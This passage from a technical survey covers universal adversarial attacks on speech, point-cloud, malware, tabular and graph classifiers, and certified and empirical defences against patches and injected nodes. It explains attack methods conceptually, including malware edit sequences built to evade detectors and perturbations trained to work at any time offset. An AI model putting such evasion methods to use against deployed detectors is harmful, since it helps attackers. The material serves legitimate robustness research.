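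Random noise with the same limit did far worse on DeepSpeech, so the direction of the change matters here too. The evidence for transfer to WaveNet is weaker because there is no such comparison, and the success rate rises steeply with loudness, so part of the 63.3% may be an effect of noise in general. Neekhara and colleagues also say that 1,000 training recordings are enough for a success rate of 80.47%, but their main results give the same figure for 5,000, so either the extra recordings made no difference or one of the figures is a mistake.

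Others have applied the idea to speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition* (2020) trains a generator to produce the perturbations. *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) aims to make a system that distinguishes 109 speakers identify the person talking as a different speaker chosen by the attacker.

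### When the signal starts late

Neekhara and colleagues always start the signal at the first sample of the recording and trim it or pad it with silence at the end. This is realistic for an attacker who edits a file, but one who plays the signal from a loudspeaker doesn't know when the victim will start talking or when the device will start listening. The signal then has to work at any offset in time, just as a printed sticker has to work anywhere in the picture.

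The remedy is also the same. The attacker can draw a random delay $\tau$ at each training step and maximise

$$\mathbb E_{x,\tau}\big[\mathcal L\big(x+\mathrm{shift}_{\tau}(v)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathcal L$ is high when the transcription is wrong. The signal of Neekhara and colleagues has 150,000 samples, a little over nine seconds at 16,000 samples per second. Played in a loop, it could be at any of 150,000 points when the recording starts. A signal that repeats every half second has only 8,000 different starting points, so it has far fewer cases to cover.

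A universal signal may already tolerate some delay. People start talking at different moments after the recording begins, so the signal can't depend on exact alignment with particular words. But it might depend on alignment with the frames the recogniser divides the sound into. Neekhara and colleagues didn't test other offsets, so their 89.1% applies only to a signal that starts with the recording.

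The same issue arises with other measurements over time, such as those from medical devices or power meters. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019) applied image attacks to such data and found that the altered series transferred between networks. However, these attacks compute a new change for each series, as do FGSM, iFGSM and PGD, the three gradient methods that *GENADA* (2026) lists as standard baselines. A fixed signal would have to be aligned to a common starting point, such as the beginning of a heartbeat, or trained over random delays.

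### Points without an order

A laser scanner or a 3D model represents an object as a point cloud, a list of points with three coordinates each. An attacker can move the existing points slightly or add new ones, and this choice matters for a universal attack.

Point displacements don't carry over from one object to another. *Universal Spectral Adversarial Attacks for Deformable Shapes* (2021) explains that adding the same list of displacements to two point clouds makes sense only if both list corresponding points in the same order. Point 17 may be the wingtip of one aeroplane and the tail of another. Even when the points match perfectly, the displacements depend on the object's pose. A shift that pushes a fingertip outward when an arm hangs down may push it sideways when the arm is raised. The paper therefore calls for a definition of "adding" that suits shapes. It works with a shape's spectrum,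 which resembles the frequencies at which the shape would vibrate and stays the same when the points are renumbered.

Adding points avoids the problem of order and is a more natural counterpart to the patch. In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) attacked PointNet, a widely used network for point clouds, by shifting points and by adding them. The added points were either scattered or grouped into one to three small clusters shaped like everyday objects, such as balls or aeroplanes. The familiar shapes are meant to avoid arousing suspicion, much as the tie-dye pattern disguised the toaster patch.

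PointNet's design suggests why a cluster might work on many objects. In its basic form, the network computes a list of features for each point separately and keeps the highest value of each feature. If $F_k(X)$ is the value of feature $k$ for a cloud $X$, adding a cluster $P$ gives

$$F_k(X\cup P)=\max\big(F_k(X),\,F_k(P)\big).$$

Suppose a feature reaches 3 for one object and 5 for another. Adding a cluster that reaches 8 makes the result 8 for both, so the network can no longer tell them apart by this feature. A cluster that has the highest value for enough features would largely determine the label of any object. But the cluster can only raise feature values, so it can't hide an object that the network recognises by a feature with an even higher value.

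This argument makes a universal cluster plausible but doesn't show how often one would succeed. Finding one cluster that fools the network on most objects is harder than adding points to fool it on a given object, so results for individual objects don't show whether a universal cluster would work.

### Edits that keep a program working

Malware detectors classify program files, and overwriting even a few bytes of a file at random may stop it from running. An attacker can instead change only the features that the detector computes from the file, but there may be no working program with those features.

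For programs, the counterpart of the patch is a sequence of edits. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) describes one such attack, from "Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Malware" by Labaca-Castro and colleagues. They start with a set of edits that preserve a program's format and behaviour. A greedy search then builds a short sequence of these edits, $T=t_k\circ\dots\circ t_1$, that changes the detector's classification of most malicious programs. Applying the edits in order replaces the addition $x+v$. According to the survey, a file altered this way has a high probability of evading the detector it was made for.

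Programs have one advantage over text and graphs for testing universal attacks. If the edits don't change what a malicious program does, it is still malicious, so its correct label stays the same. Anyone can check this by running the edited file in isolation.

Two studies of defences report that reusing the same changes across programs works poorly as an attack. *StratDef* (2022) collected 1,541 adversarial examples from one set of malware and 2,217 from another, all made with combinations of changes that had worked on several programs. Most detectors lost little accuracy, and StratDef, a defence that switches between models, mostly stayed above 90%. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) also found that most defences withstood such attacks, although two, DeepMTD and MTDeep, did considerably worse.

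These are weak tests of a universal attack, however. In both studies, the researchers took adversarial examples from other attacks and picked out the changes that happened to recur. They did not optimise those changes to work on as many programs as possible, which is the aim of the search by Labaca-Castro and colleagues. *StratDef* attributes the low success to weaker examples that are easier to detect. The results show that reusing changes that happen to recur isn't dangerous to these defences, but a sequence optimised for the purpose might do better.

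### Why tables are a poor fit

Banks, hospitals and insurers keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each customer or patient and a column for each property. A universal attack on this data seems easy at first, because adding a fixed $v$ to every record shifts all of a linear classifier's scores by the same amount, and a fraudster only needs to shift them in one direction, from "fraud" to "legitimate".

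The hard part is finding a $v$ that leaves every record valid. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) contrasts tables with images, sound and text, whose features are all of one type. A table may mix amounts of money, dates and categories. Models usually represent a category as a group of zeros with a single one, so three kinds of marital status become $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Adding $(-1,1,0)$ turns the first status into the second, but it turns the third into $(-1,1,1)$, which matches no status. In some tables, most of the model's inputs represent categories. In Adult, a census dataset, eight of the 14 columns are categories, and they become 99 of the model's 105 inputs.

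Columns also depend on each other. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a total debt that has to equal the sum of a mortgage and a credit card debt. A fixed change can satisfy this rule by adding 1,000 to both the mortgage and the total. Limits are harder to satisfy, because the same change can be valid for one record and invalid for another. If a loan may not exceed 40% of income, an applicant who earns 50,000 can borrow at most 20,000. Adding 2,000 to the loan is then valid if the applicant wants to borrow 10,000, but not if they want to borrow 19,000.

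An attacker could overwrite a few columns with fixed values instead of adding to them, as a patch overwrites pixels. That solves the problem with categories, but a table has no background to put the patch in and no interchangeable positions. A sticker can go in any corner of a photograph because that corner could have shown anything, whereas the number 40 means one thing under "age" and another under "hours worked per week". The attacker may be unable to change some columns, such as date of birth, and changing others can change the right answer. As Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, changing "employed" to "unemployed" is a single edit, and a bank may rightly refuse the loan as a result.

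Researchers disagree about whether an attack on a table must leave the true label unchanged. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite Kireev and colleagues, who argue that an attack is a real threat if it is feasible and achieves the adversary's goal, even if the true label changes. This standard is reasonable for measuring the harm to a bank but less useful for finding out whether a model has made a mistake.

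### Universal attacks on tables in the literature

Attacks on single records work once researchers adapt them to these rules. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports that its gradient method lowered accuracy by up to 81 percentage points more than earlier gradient attacks did, but the method computes a separate change for each record.

Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies with 61 different attacks, using searches that ended in March 2025, and described none of the attacks as universal. Two come close to being universal. A 2021 attack on a credit card fraud detector adds a fixed constant to continuous columns. The other, FIGA, picks the most informative columns and moves them toward the average of the other class. The direction is the same for every record of a class, but the size of the change depends on the record.

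Of the 53 studies in the review, 44 consider whether the altered records are feasible, but only 13 account for unchangeable columns, allowed values and dependencies together. Only 15 test whether an attack transfers to another model, and six check whether it preserves the meaning of a record.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five attacks on four models and 11 datasets. All five compute a new change for every record. Neither the review nor the benchmark contains a test of a universal attack on tables, so they leave open whether one fixed change could fool a model on most records and still pass the checks a bank would run on its data.

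## Defences for images and for graphs

Covering an adversarial patch with a grey square keeps the attack from reaching the network. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, but an image has few enough possible locations that she can try covering each one in turn. Some defences built on this idea, called certified defences, come with a proof that no patch up to a certain size can succeed on a given image, whatever the patch contains. Other defences are supported only by tests against particular attacks, which are weak evidence unless the attacker knew about the defence and could adapt to it.

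### Covering every possible position

In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) slide a grey square across the image one pixel at a time and classify every covered version. Against 5×5-pixel patches they use a 7×7 square, so that nine neighbouring positions hide any patch completely. On a 32×32 CIFAR-10 photograph, the square has 26×26 = 676 positions, and the network has to run once for each.

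Suppose all 676 covered versions of a clean photograph get the label "cat", and an attacker then adds a patch. In the worst case, she controls the label of every version in which any part of the patch is visible. The nine versions that hide the patch are identical to the same nine versions of the clean photograph, so they still get the label "cat". If another block of nine neighbouring versions shares a different label, the defence raises an alarm. Otherwise it outputs "cat", so in neither case can the attacker get a wrong label accepted.

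The defence looks for blocks of nine because the classifier may get a single covered version wrong by accident, for instance when the square hides the cat's face. In the final version, a block votes for a class if its average confidence in that class, excluding the lowest of the nine values, reaches a threshold. The proof holds for an image only if every block votes for the same class. A lower threshold lets more blocks vote, so the proof holds for more images, but it causes more false alarms on clean images.

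Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defence classifies correctly and for which the proof holds. Without the defence, McCoyd and colleagues' network classified 92.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With a high threshold, the defence kept clean accuracy at 92.4% and certified 43.8% of images. With a low threshold, it certified 77.6%, but clean accuracy fell to 78.8%.

The attacker can still set off alarms, and a car that has to read a road sign needs an answer.

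### Recovering the right label

PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, gets the right label back by using a second mask. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, give the theorem behind it. Let $\mathcal M$ be a set of masks chosen so that every possible patch lies completely inside at least one of them, and let $x\odot M$ be the image $x$ with mask $M$ applied. The clean image has to satisfy

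$$f(x\odot M_1\odot M_2)=y\quad\text{for all } M_1,M_2\in\mathcal M ,$$

which means that the network gives the correct label $y$ under every pair of masks. (The two masks may be the same, so this includes single masks.) The defence then works as follows:

1. Classify the image without a mask and with each mask in turn. If all the labels agree, output that label.
2. Otherwise, take each masked version whose label differs from that of the unmasked image, and add every second mask to it.
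3. If the label of one of these versions stays the same under every second mask, output that label.
4. If no version passes, output the label of the unmasked image.

Suppose a patch changes "banana" to "toaster". When one of the first masks covers the patch, the network labels that version "banana". Because this differs from "toaster", the defence adds the second masks, and by the condition above the label stays "banana" under all of them. A version with some other wrong label can't pass this test. Its first mask left at least part of the patch visible, but one of the second masks covers the patch completely. The network then sees the clean photograph under two masks and changes the label to "banana".

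Checking the condition takes a lot of computation. With 36 masks, the network has to run 666 times per image, once for each mask and once for each of the 630 pairs. Zhou and colleagues cite 38 to 40 hours for certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with PatchCleanser, or nearly three seconds per image. Everyday use takes less computation when the predictions for all the single masks agree, because the second round is then unnecessary.

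The condition is also hard to meet, since one error among the 666 versions loses the certificate. If each version had an independent 0.1% chance of being misclassified, about half of all images would fail. A classifier therefore has to be very good at recognising partly hidden objects. McCoyd and colleagues found their defence extremely ineffective when they skipped training on covered images.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) shows how much PatchCleanser gains from training networks to handle its masks. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of German traffic signs on one network and 4.8% on another, for patches covering 2.4% of the image. Mask-aware training raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

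The paper also measured accuracy under real adversarial patches. PatchCleanser with ordinary training did slightly worse than no defence because the masks caused errors. With mask-aware training, accuracy under attack was 80.9% and 85.7%. These patches targeted the undefended networks, so this part of the test didn't include an attacker who knew about the defence. The certified figures hold for any patch of the assumed size, even if the attacker knows about the defence.

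### Can one round of masks be enough?

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim in *CertMask* to get a stronger result with a single round of masking. Their masks overlap so that exactly $k$ of them cover any patch, with $k=6$ in the main experiments. If the labels predicted for the masked images disagree and one class appears exactly $k$ times, the defence outputs that class. Otherwise, it outputs the most common one. For patches covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph, they report a certified accuracy of 75.5% with a vision transformer, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser with the same type of network.

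An attacker can still defeat the voting rule. Suppose there are 30 masks, and the six that cover the patch give the correct label, "banana". The attacker may control the other 24 labels, and she makes 23 of them "toaster" and leaves one as "banana". "Banana" now appears seven times, so no class appears exactly six times, and the defence outputs "toaster". She may not even have to arrange the extra vote, because a mask that covers most of the patch can be enough to restore the correct label.

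The paper's four theorems are about how many masks it takes to cover a patch $k$ times, and they don't close this gap. If every single-masked version of a clean image gets the right label, the defender is sure to notice a conflict after an attack, as in Minority Reports, but she can't be sure which of the conflicting labels is right. The 13-point gain over PatchCleanser may therefore come from comparing a guarantee of detection with a guarantee of the correct label.

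### When the image already contains a patch

All of these certificates are computed on clean test images. A system in use receives images that may already contain a patch, so it would help to know whether the recovered label can be trusted. Zhou and colleagues prove that PatchCleanser can't certify its output when an attack has changed the network's label, even if that output is correct. Masking the patch restores the correct label, but this differs from the label for the unmasked image, so the image fails the certification test.

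Their own defence, MRCert, tests combinations of up to four masks and assumes that the input image contains at most one patch. They attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with 16×16 patches, which cover 0.5% of the image. MRCert returned the right label with a valid certificate for 35.1% of the photographs that the undefended network got wrong after the attack. With 32×32 patches, which cover 2% of the image, it did so for 24.8%. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, scored zero in both cases, as the theorem predicts.

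The extra masks make the condition harder to meet. MRCert certified 39.5% of clean images against 32×32 patches, while PatchCURE certified 53.4%. Their clean accuracy was almost the same, at 81.3% and 81.4% respectively.

### Limiting what one region can influence

The defender can also build the network so that a small region of the image can affect only a small share of its internal features. In PatchGuard (2021), each feature depends on only a small window of the image. If the windows are 17 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart, a patch 32 pixels wide touches at most six windows in each direction, or 36 of the 676 windows in a 224×224 image. PatchGuard then masks features instead of pixels.

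Derandomised smoothing, from 2020, uses votes. It classifies many narrow strips of the image separately and outputs the class with the most votes. A patch of width $p$ touches at most $\Delta=p+s-1$ strips of width $s$ when there is one strip for every column of pixels. At worst, each of those strips switches from the leading class to its closest rival, which reduces the lead by two votes. The label is therefore safe if

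$$n_{\text{first}}-n_{\text{second}}>2\Delta .$$

With strips 19 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide, $\Delta$ is 50, and the leading class needs to be more than 100 votes ahead.

Both approaches lose accuracy because no part of the network processes the whole object before the network combines the evidence. Lyu and colleagues compared them with PatchCleanser on ImageNet. Without the defence, the two networks used with PatchCleanser scored 84.8% (vision transformer) and 82.3% (ResNet).

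| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.8–84.1% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet | 81.4–81.7% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| PatchGuard, better of two versions | 54.1–55.1% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| Derandomised smoothing | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |

Vision transformers have narrowed the gap because they handle partial images better. Zhou and colleagues list three smoothing defences that use these models, with clean accuracy of 69% to 71% and certified accuracy of 38% to 41% for patches covering 2% of the image.

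The assumed patch size limits all of these guarantees. A certificate for 2% patches doesn't apply to a sticker covering 10% of the image, about the size Brown and colleagues' patches needed. Zhou and colleagues found that neither PatchCURE nor the smoothing defence they tested could certify any 224×224 image against two patches of 48×48 pixels.

### Strong signals inside the network

Early empirical defences relied on what patches usually look like. Local Gradient Smoothing, for example, suppresses regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, because trained patches tend to be full of fine texture. An attacker who knows this can train a smoother patch.

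Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, looked for a property that the attacker can't easily do without. A layer of a convolutional network produces a list of feature values at each position, and the norm of this list measures how strong the response is. They found that a universal patch produces a far larger norm at its own position than elsewhere. In ResNet-50, the change caused by the patch averaged 1.05 times the typical norm of a clean image in an early block and 3.39 times in the last block.

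Because the network averages its final features over all positions, the few that the patch affects have to outweigh the rest. Let $\tilde f_{ij}$ be the clean features at position $(i,j)$ and $f^*_{ij}$ the change caused by the patch. Under some simplifying assumptions, an attack succeeds only if

$$\sum_{i,j}\big(\sqrt2\,\|f^*_{ij}\|-\|\tilde f_{ij}\|\big)>0 .$$

The factor $\sqrt2$ appears because the best possible change points partly toward the target class and partly away from the original one. ResNet-50 has 49 positions. If the patch affected only five of them, all equally, the change at each would have to be at least $49/(5\sqrt2)\approx 6.9$ times the average clean norm. In practice the effect fades with distance from the patch, so the change is spread over more positions. Taking this into account, Yu and colleagues estimate a minimum ratio of 2.2, and 99.2% of their test images exceeded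 it. The estimate assumes that the clean features point exactly toward the correct class, so it isn't a proof.

Their defence, feature norm clipping, shortens any feature list that is much longer than the average:

$$g_{ij}=\frac{f_{ij}}{\|f_{ij}\|}\,\min\big(\|f_{ij}\|,\ \alpha\,\overline{\|f\|}\big),$$

where $\overline{\|f\|}$ is the average norm over all positions and $\alpha$ is set close to 1. Suppose 48 positions have a norm of 10 and the patch's position has a norm of 200. The average is about 13.9, so with $\alpha=1.1$ the defence cuts the 200 down to about 15.3. The patch's share of the total drops from 29% to 3%. Yu and colleagues insert this step after every block of the network, which adds about 5% to the computation for ResNet-50 and requires no retraining beyond an update of some normalisation statistics.

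They tested it on ImageNet with universal "toaster" patches covering 5% of the image, made with the methods of Brown and colleagues and of Karmon and colleagues. In every case, the attacker knew the defence and computed the patch against the defended network. Digital Watermarking, another early defence, erases the region that seems to matter most to the label.

| Defence on ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Under Brown and colleagues' attack | Under Karmon and colleagues' attack |
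|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 69.8% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Digital Watermarking | 42.4% | 32.3% | 32.7% |
| PatchGuard | 67.0% | 33.8% | 31.6% |
| Feature norm clipping, $\alpha=1.1$ | 73.3% | 59.6% | 59.5% |

Local Gradient Smoothing does not protect against an attacker who knows about the defence. Digital Watermarking keeps some accuracy under attack but often erases the object in clean photographs. The row for PatchGuard is a little unfair to the method, because Yu and colleagues applied it to an ordinary network, whose features each depend on a much larger area of the image than PatchGuard was designed for.

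Feature norm clipping has weaknesses that fit the explanation. A long, thin patch spreads its influence over more positions, and accuracy under attack was 58.3% for a square patch and 55.4% for one four times as wide as it was high (both with $\alpha=1$). Accuracy was 50.6% against patches made for a single image, which don't have to overpower every background. The argument also depends on averaging over positions, so it doesn't apply to a patch that diverts attention in a transformer.

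### Training against the attack

A universal perturbation stays the same from one input to the next, so a network can practise on it. Universal adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that do well even under the most damaging single perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|v\|\le\xi}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal L(f_\theta(x+v),\,y)\big].$$

At each step, the defender adds the current $v$ to a batch of images and computes the gradient of the loss. She adjusts the weights to lower the loss and $v$ to raise it. Both updates use the same gradient calculation, whereas ordinary adversarial training runs a separate attack on every image. The same scheme works for a patch if she pastes it at a random position instead of adding it.

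The network may learn to resist only the perturbations used in its training. One network can have several nearly perpendicular universal perturbations, so resistance to one may give little protection against another. A fair test therefore requires computing a new perturbation against the trained network.

Yu and colleagues ran such a test on a related method, Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), which trains the network on simulated patch attacks. They used CIFAR-10 because DOA required too much computation for ImageNet. Under a new universal patch aimed at the class "dog", accuracy was 28.1% without a defence, 46.9% with DOA, 54.7% with feature norm clipping and 68.0% with both, which suggests that the two defences correct different weaknesses. Using both lowered clean accuracy only from 94.1% to 91.9%.

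The attacks used in adversarial training also have to resemble the real one. In PatchMap, the network trained on faint perturbations gained little protection against large patches.

### Detecting patches that nobody has seen before

A defender can also try to detect images that contain a patch, rather than make the network resist it. This is easy if the defender already has the patch. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained detectors on the ten patches of ImageNet-Patch, pasted into photographs from ImageNet and COCO. A detector that used features from the convolutional network VGG-16 and a conventional classifier called AdaBoost was right about 99% of the time when the patch had been included in its training data.

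To test unseen patches, Kumar and Agarwal trained detectors on one patch at a time and tested them on the other nine. The best detector was now a linear classifier on the features of a vision transformer, with an average accuracy of 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. Averages on ImageNet ranged from 73% to 84% depending on the training patch. Adding ordinary image noise lowered accuracy by another five to six points. Kumar and Agarwal warn that the 99% figure can give a false sense of security, since a defender can't predict which patches attackers will use.

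A detector with 80% accuracy would be hard to use where attacks are rare. Suppose it is right on 80% of both patched and clean images, and ten images in 10,000 contain a patch. It catches eight of the ten and raises about 2,000 false alarms. However, a real defender could train on all ten patches instead of one, which might help the detector considerably in recognising new ones.

This study tested the detector on patches that Pintor and colleagues designed only to fool classifiers. An attacker who knew about the detector could add its output to the loss and train a patch that fools both the classifier and the detector, much as Subramanya and colleagues trained patches to hide from Grad-CAM. The 77% to 80% figure is therefore more likely to overstate than to understate the detector's performance against such an attacker.

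### One list of suspects for a whole graph

Attacks on graphs also often link different victims to the same nodes. *GUARD* ran three attacks that choose new links separately for each victim, and counted how often they chose each node to link to. On Cora, 50 nodes accounted for almost 90% of the choices, and on PubMed, 50 nodes accounted for 80%. Many of these nodes had only one or two links, so a GCN gives them more weight.

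*GUARD* removes any links between a node that needs protection and a fixed list of suspects, the $k$ nodes with the highest score

$$I(v)=\frac{1}{d_v^{\alpha}}\Big(\max_c s_{v,c}-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{u\in L}s_{v,y_u}\Big).$$

Here $d_v$ is the number of links of node $v$, $s_{v,c}$ is the raw score for class $c$ that a simplified GCN computes from the node's features alone, and $L$ is a set of labelled nodes with classes $y_u$. The term in large brackets is high when the features of $v$ strongly indicate one class, so that a link to $v$ would shift the predictions for most other nodes towards a wrong class. In the experiments $\alpha$ is 2, so a node with one link scores 16 times as high as an equally distinctive node with four.

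The table shows the accuracy of a GCN on four graphs, with and without *GUARD*. The attack is SGA, which could change as many links for each victim node as that node had.

| | Cora | PubMed | arXiv | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,485 | 19,717 | 169,343 | 232,965 |
| Suspects on the list | 200 | 500 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| No attack, no defence | 82.7% | 84.2% | 65.1% | 92.7% |
| No attack, *GUARD* | 82.7% | 84.3% | 65.0% | 92.7% |
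| SGA, no defence | 13.8% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| SGA, nodes with the fewest links as suspects | 38.7% | 4.0% | 10.1% | 86.5% |
| SGA, *GUARD* | 81.7% | 77.6% | 62.3% | 89.8% |

*GUARD* restores nearly all of the lost accuracy on Cora and most of it elsewhere. Listing the nodes with the fewest links is much less effective on three of the graphs, so the features matter too. Once the simplified GCN has been trained, *GUARD*'s list takes less than a third of a second to compute, even on arXiv. Results against other attacks are more mixed. Under Nettack on Cora, accuracy was 56.4% with *GUARD*, compared with 65.2% for an older defence that replaces the graph with a smoothed approximation. But the older defence lowers accuracy to 77.8% when there is no attack.

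Removing honest links, as *GUARD* does, seems to do little harm on average. The experiments don't include a count of these links, but a rough estimate is possible for Cora. If the 200 suspects have one or two links each, their links make up about 4% to 8% of the roughly 5,000 in the graph, and the defence ignores each link only when protecting the node at the other end. Particular nodes could still be harmed more than the average suggests. In a social network, many of the suspects would be newcomers with few friends, and a person whose friends are mostly newcomers would lose much of the evidence in his favour.

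None of the attackers in these tests knew about the list. An attacker who did could choose from the more than 90% of Cora's nodes that aren't on it. In the GUA experiments, even random nodes of one class fooled the GCN on most victims, and leaving out 8% of the candidates would hardly change that.

The tests also don't include GUA or any attack that adds nodes. A list computed before the attack can't contain injected nodes. Recomputing it might not help against GUAP, whose injected nodes can have almost 400 links each, because dividing by the square of that number would put them near the bottom of the ranking. The *GUARD* paper names attacks on nodes and features as a limitation.

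### Guarantees against injected nodes

The masking proof for images works because a patch has a known size and a limited number of possible positions, so 36 masks can be enough. On a graph, the attacker's nodes can be any of the victim's neighbours or their neighbours, as in TUA. If 100 nodes lie within two links of the victim, there are about 186 billion ways to choose eight of them to mask.

Neighbourhoods also vary in size. A mask that hides eight neighbours removes 8% of the neighbours of a node that has 100, but it can remove all four neighbours of a typical Cora node, leaving the GCN with only that node's own features. The defender also can't treat each victim separately, as she can with photographs, because neighbourhoods overlap. A single injected node may belong to thousands of them, so one set of injected nodes can threaten many predictions at once.

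The vote-counting argument from derandomised smoothing carries over better. The defender assigns every node to one of $T$ groups by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other nodes. She then classifies the victim $T$ times. Each time, only the nodes in one group may pass information to their neighbours, and the GCN averages only the information it receives from that group. An injected node belongs to one group, so it can change only one of the $T$ votes, however many links it has. With $m$ injected nodes, the label is safe if

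$$n_{\text{first}}-n_{\text{second}}>2m .$$

If 45 of 60 votes go to one class and 15 to another, the lead of 30 protects the victim against 14 injected nodes. GUAP used 29 on Cora, and protecting against that many would take a lead of more than 58 votes, so all 60 would have to agree. GUAP's weak results on models that sample neighbours suggest that using only some of the neighbours at a time also helps, even without a proof of protection.

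On a sparse graph, this guarantee leaves most votes without information from the victim's neighbours. If the victim has four neighbours, their information reaches at most four of the 60 votes. In the other 56 or more, the GCN uses only the victim's own features. The certificate is therefore strong only for nodes that the model could have classified almost as well without the graph.
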